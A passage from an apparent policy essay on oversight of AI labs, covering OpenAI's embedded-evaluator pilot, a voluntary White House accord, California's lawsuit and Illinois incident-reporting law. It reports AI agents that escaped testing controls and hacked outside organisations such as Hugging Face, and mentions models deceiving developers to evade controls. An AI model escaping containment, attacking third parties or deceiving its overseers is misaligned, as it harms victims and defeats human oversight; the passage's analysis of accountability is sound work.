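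| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | The pilot lasts six weeks |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported OpenAI's reply that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, said the company controlled too much for the assessments to be independent.

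Zvi Mowshowitz was more positive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he called the partners credible and their investigations valuable, but concluded that the pilot didn't meet Altman's pledge. Under the publication terms he describes, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This makes it harder for OpenAI to hide a bad result by staying silent.

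A lab could still game the pilot, because the first phase of METR's assessment covers only one training run. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI could watch it closely and be careless with the others. METR would learn more about OpenAI's usual practice if it could pick a run without warning.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei and Altman made their pledges, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. It is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that breaks it risks only bad publicity.

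Outsiders can check the accord more easily than many of the White House commitments of 2023, because they can see whether a company has an external auditor. But the promise to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", quoted in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), sets no minimum for access. CNBC reported that questions about evaluators' funding, access and reporting remained unanswered. A company could arguably keep the promise by paying a friendly consultancy for a two-week review.

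The accord may already have made a stronger promise easier to abandon. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presented its pilot as fulfilling its commitments under the accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge of employee-level access. He thought the pilot plausibly satisfied the accord. A company that makes two promises can point to the weaker one, and readers who don't remember the stronger one will think it has kept its word.

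Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to have evaluators before they signed the accord, so their evaluators are poor evidence that it works. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI are a better test. If they gave evaluators the same access and freedom to publish that METR has at Anthropic, the accord would probably have changed their behaviour.

### Suing over misleading claims

States can also punish misleading safety claims under older laws. On 16 November Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's consumer protection law. His office alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran tests under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Bonta is in effect accusing OpenAI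 of displaying safety that differed from its practice, but no court has tested the accusation.

OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. Its spokesperson said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab had found.

California's suit against OpenAI is the first by a state over the summer's cyberattacks. In Reuters' account, *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, the state doesn't claim that OpenAI broke its published framework, so the case may not test whether frameworks bind the labs that write them.

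A lawsuit can bring out evidence that a lab would never volunteer, because a court can order it to hand over documents, but this may take a long time. According to the complaint, quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The state pays its own investigators, so they don't depend on OpenAI for future work, but they do depend on it for information until a court intervenes.

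Liability also gives insurers a reason to check labs. Unlike an auditor paid a fixed fee, an insurer loses money if lenient inspections lead to accidents it has to cover. But insurers usually set prices from records of past losses, and few exist for frontier AI. Liability also works poorly for catastrophes. A lab with assets worth 100 can lose at most 100, whether an accident does 100 or 10,000 in damage, so the lab and an insurer with limited cover have no more financial reason to prevent the larger accident than the smaller one.

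### Reporting incidents without punishing candour

Bonta's case relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. His office says the company has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. A lab that looked less carefully for such incidents, or admitted fewer of them, would have given him less evidence. Reuters reported that AI companies have often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers found them.

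Suppose a lab loses 20 points of reputation if it reports an incident publicly, and an incident it hides has a 30% chance of coming out anyway. Without a further penalty, a lab that hides the incident loses only 6 points on average. The extra penalty for being caught hiding it must exceed the equivalent of about 47 points before the lab does better by reporting. But if the lab can report confidentially and lose only 5 points, reporting is slightly better for it than hiding even without the extra penalty.

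Illinois keeps incident reports confidential. The public can't obtain them under the state's freedom of information law, and the state will publish only anonymous totals, starting in 2029. Confidentiality should make labs more willing to report, but investors, applicants and customers won't learn which labs had the incidents, so only officials will be able to reward the labs with better records.

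The Illinois definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Most of its categories require death, injury or catastrophic damage. The exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI could have argued that the Hugging Face attack didn't qualify, because nobody was hurt and the attack began during a cybersecurity test.

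The 72-hour deadline starts only when a developer learns enough to believe an incident has happened. Anthropic's models first broke into an outside organisation in April, but if the company learned of it only in July, the deadline would have started in July. A lab with poor monitoring can therefore report late, or never, without breaking this rule. Illinois partly makes up for this by letting members of the public report incidents too, so a victim like Hugging Face could have told the state first. The state charges large developers the cost of running the system, whether or not it finds anything.

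Employees are the other main source of evidence that a lab did not choose to show. Illinois forbids developers to punish safety staff for reporting a serious danger or a violation of the Act to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. It also bans contracts that prevent such reports, so a lab couldn't enforce a non-disparagement agreement like OpenAI's old one to stop them. But these rules cover only employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic, might not have qualified. The Act also doesn't protect reports to journalists.

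Embedded evaluators aren't on the list either, although they need honest conversations with staff to do their work. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, evaluators embedded at OpenAI might not learn what its staff know.
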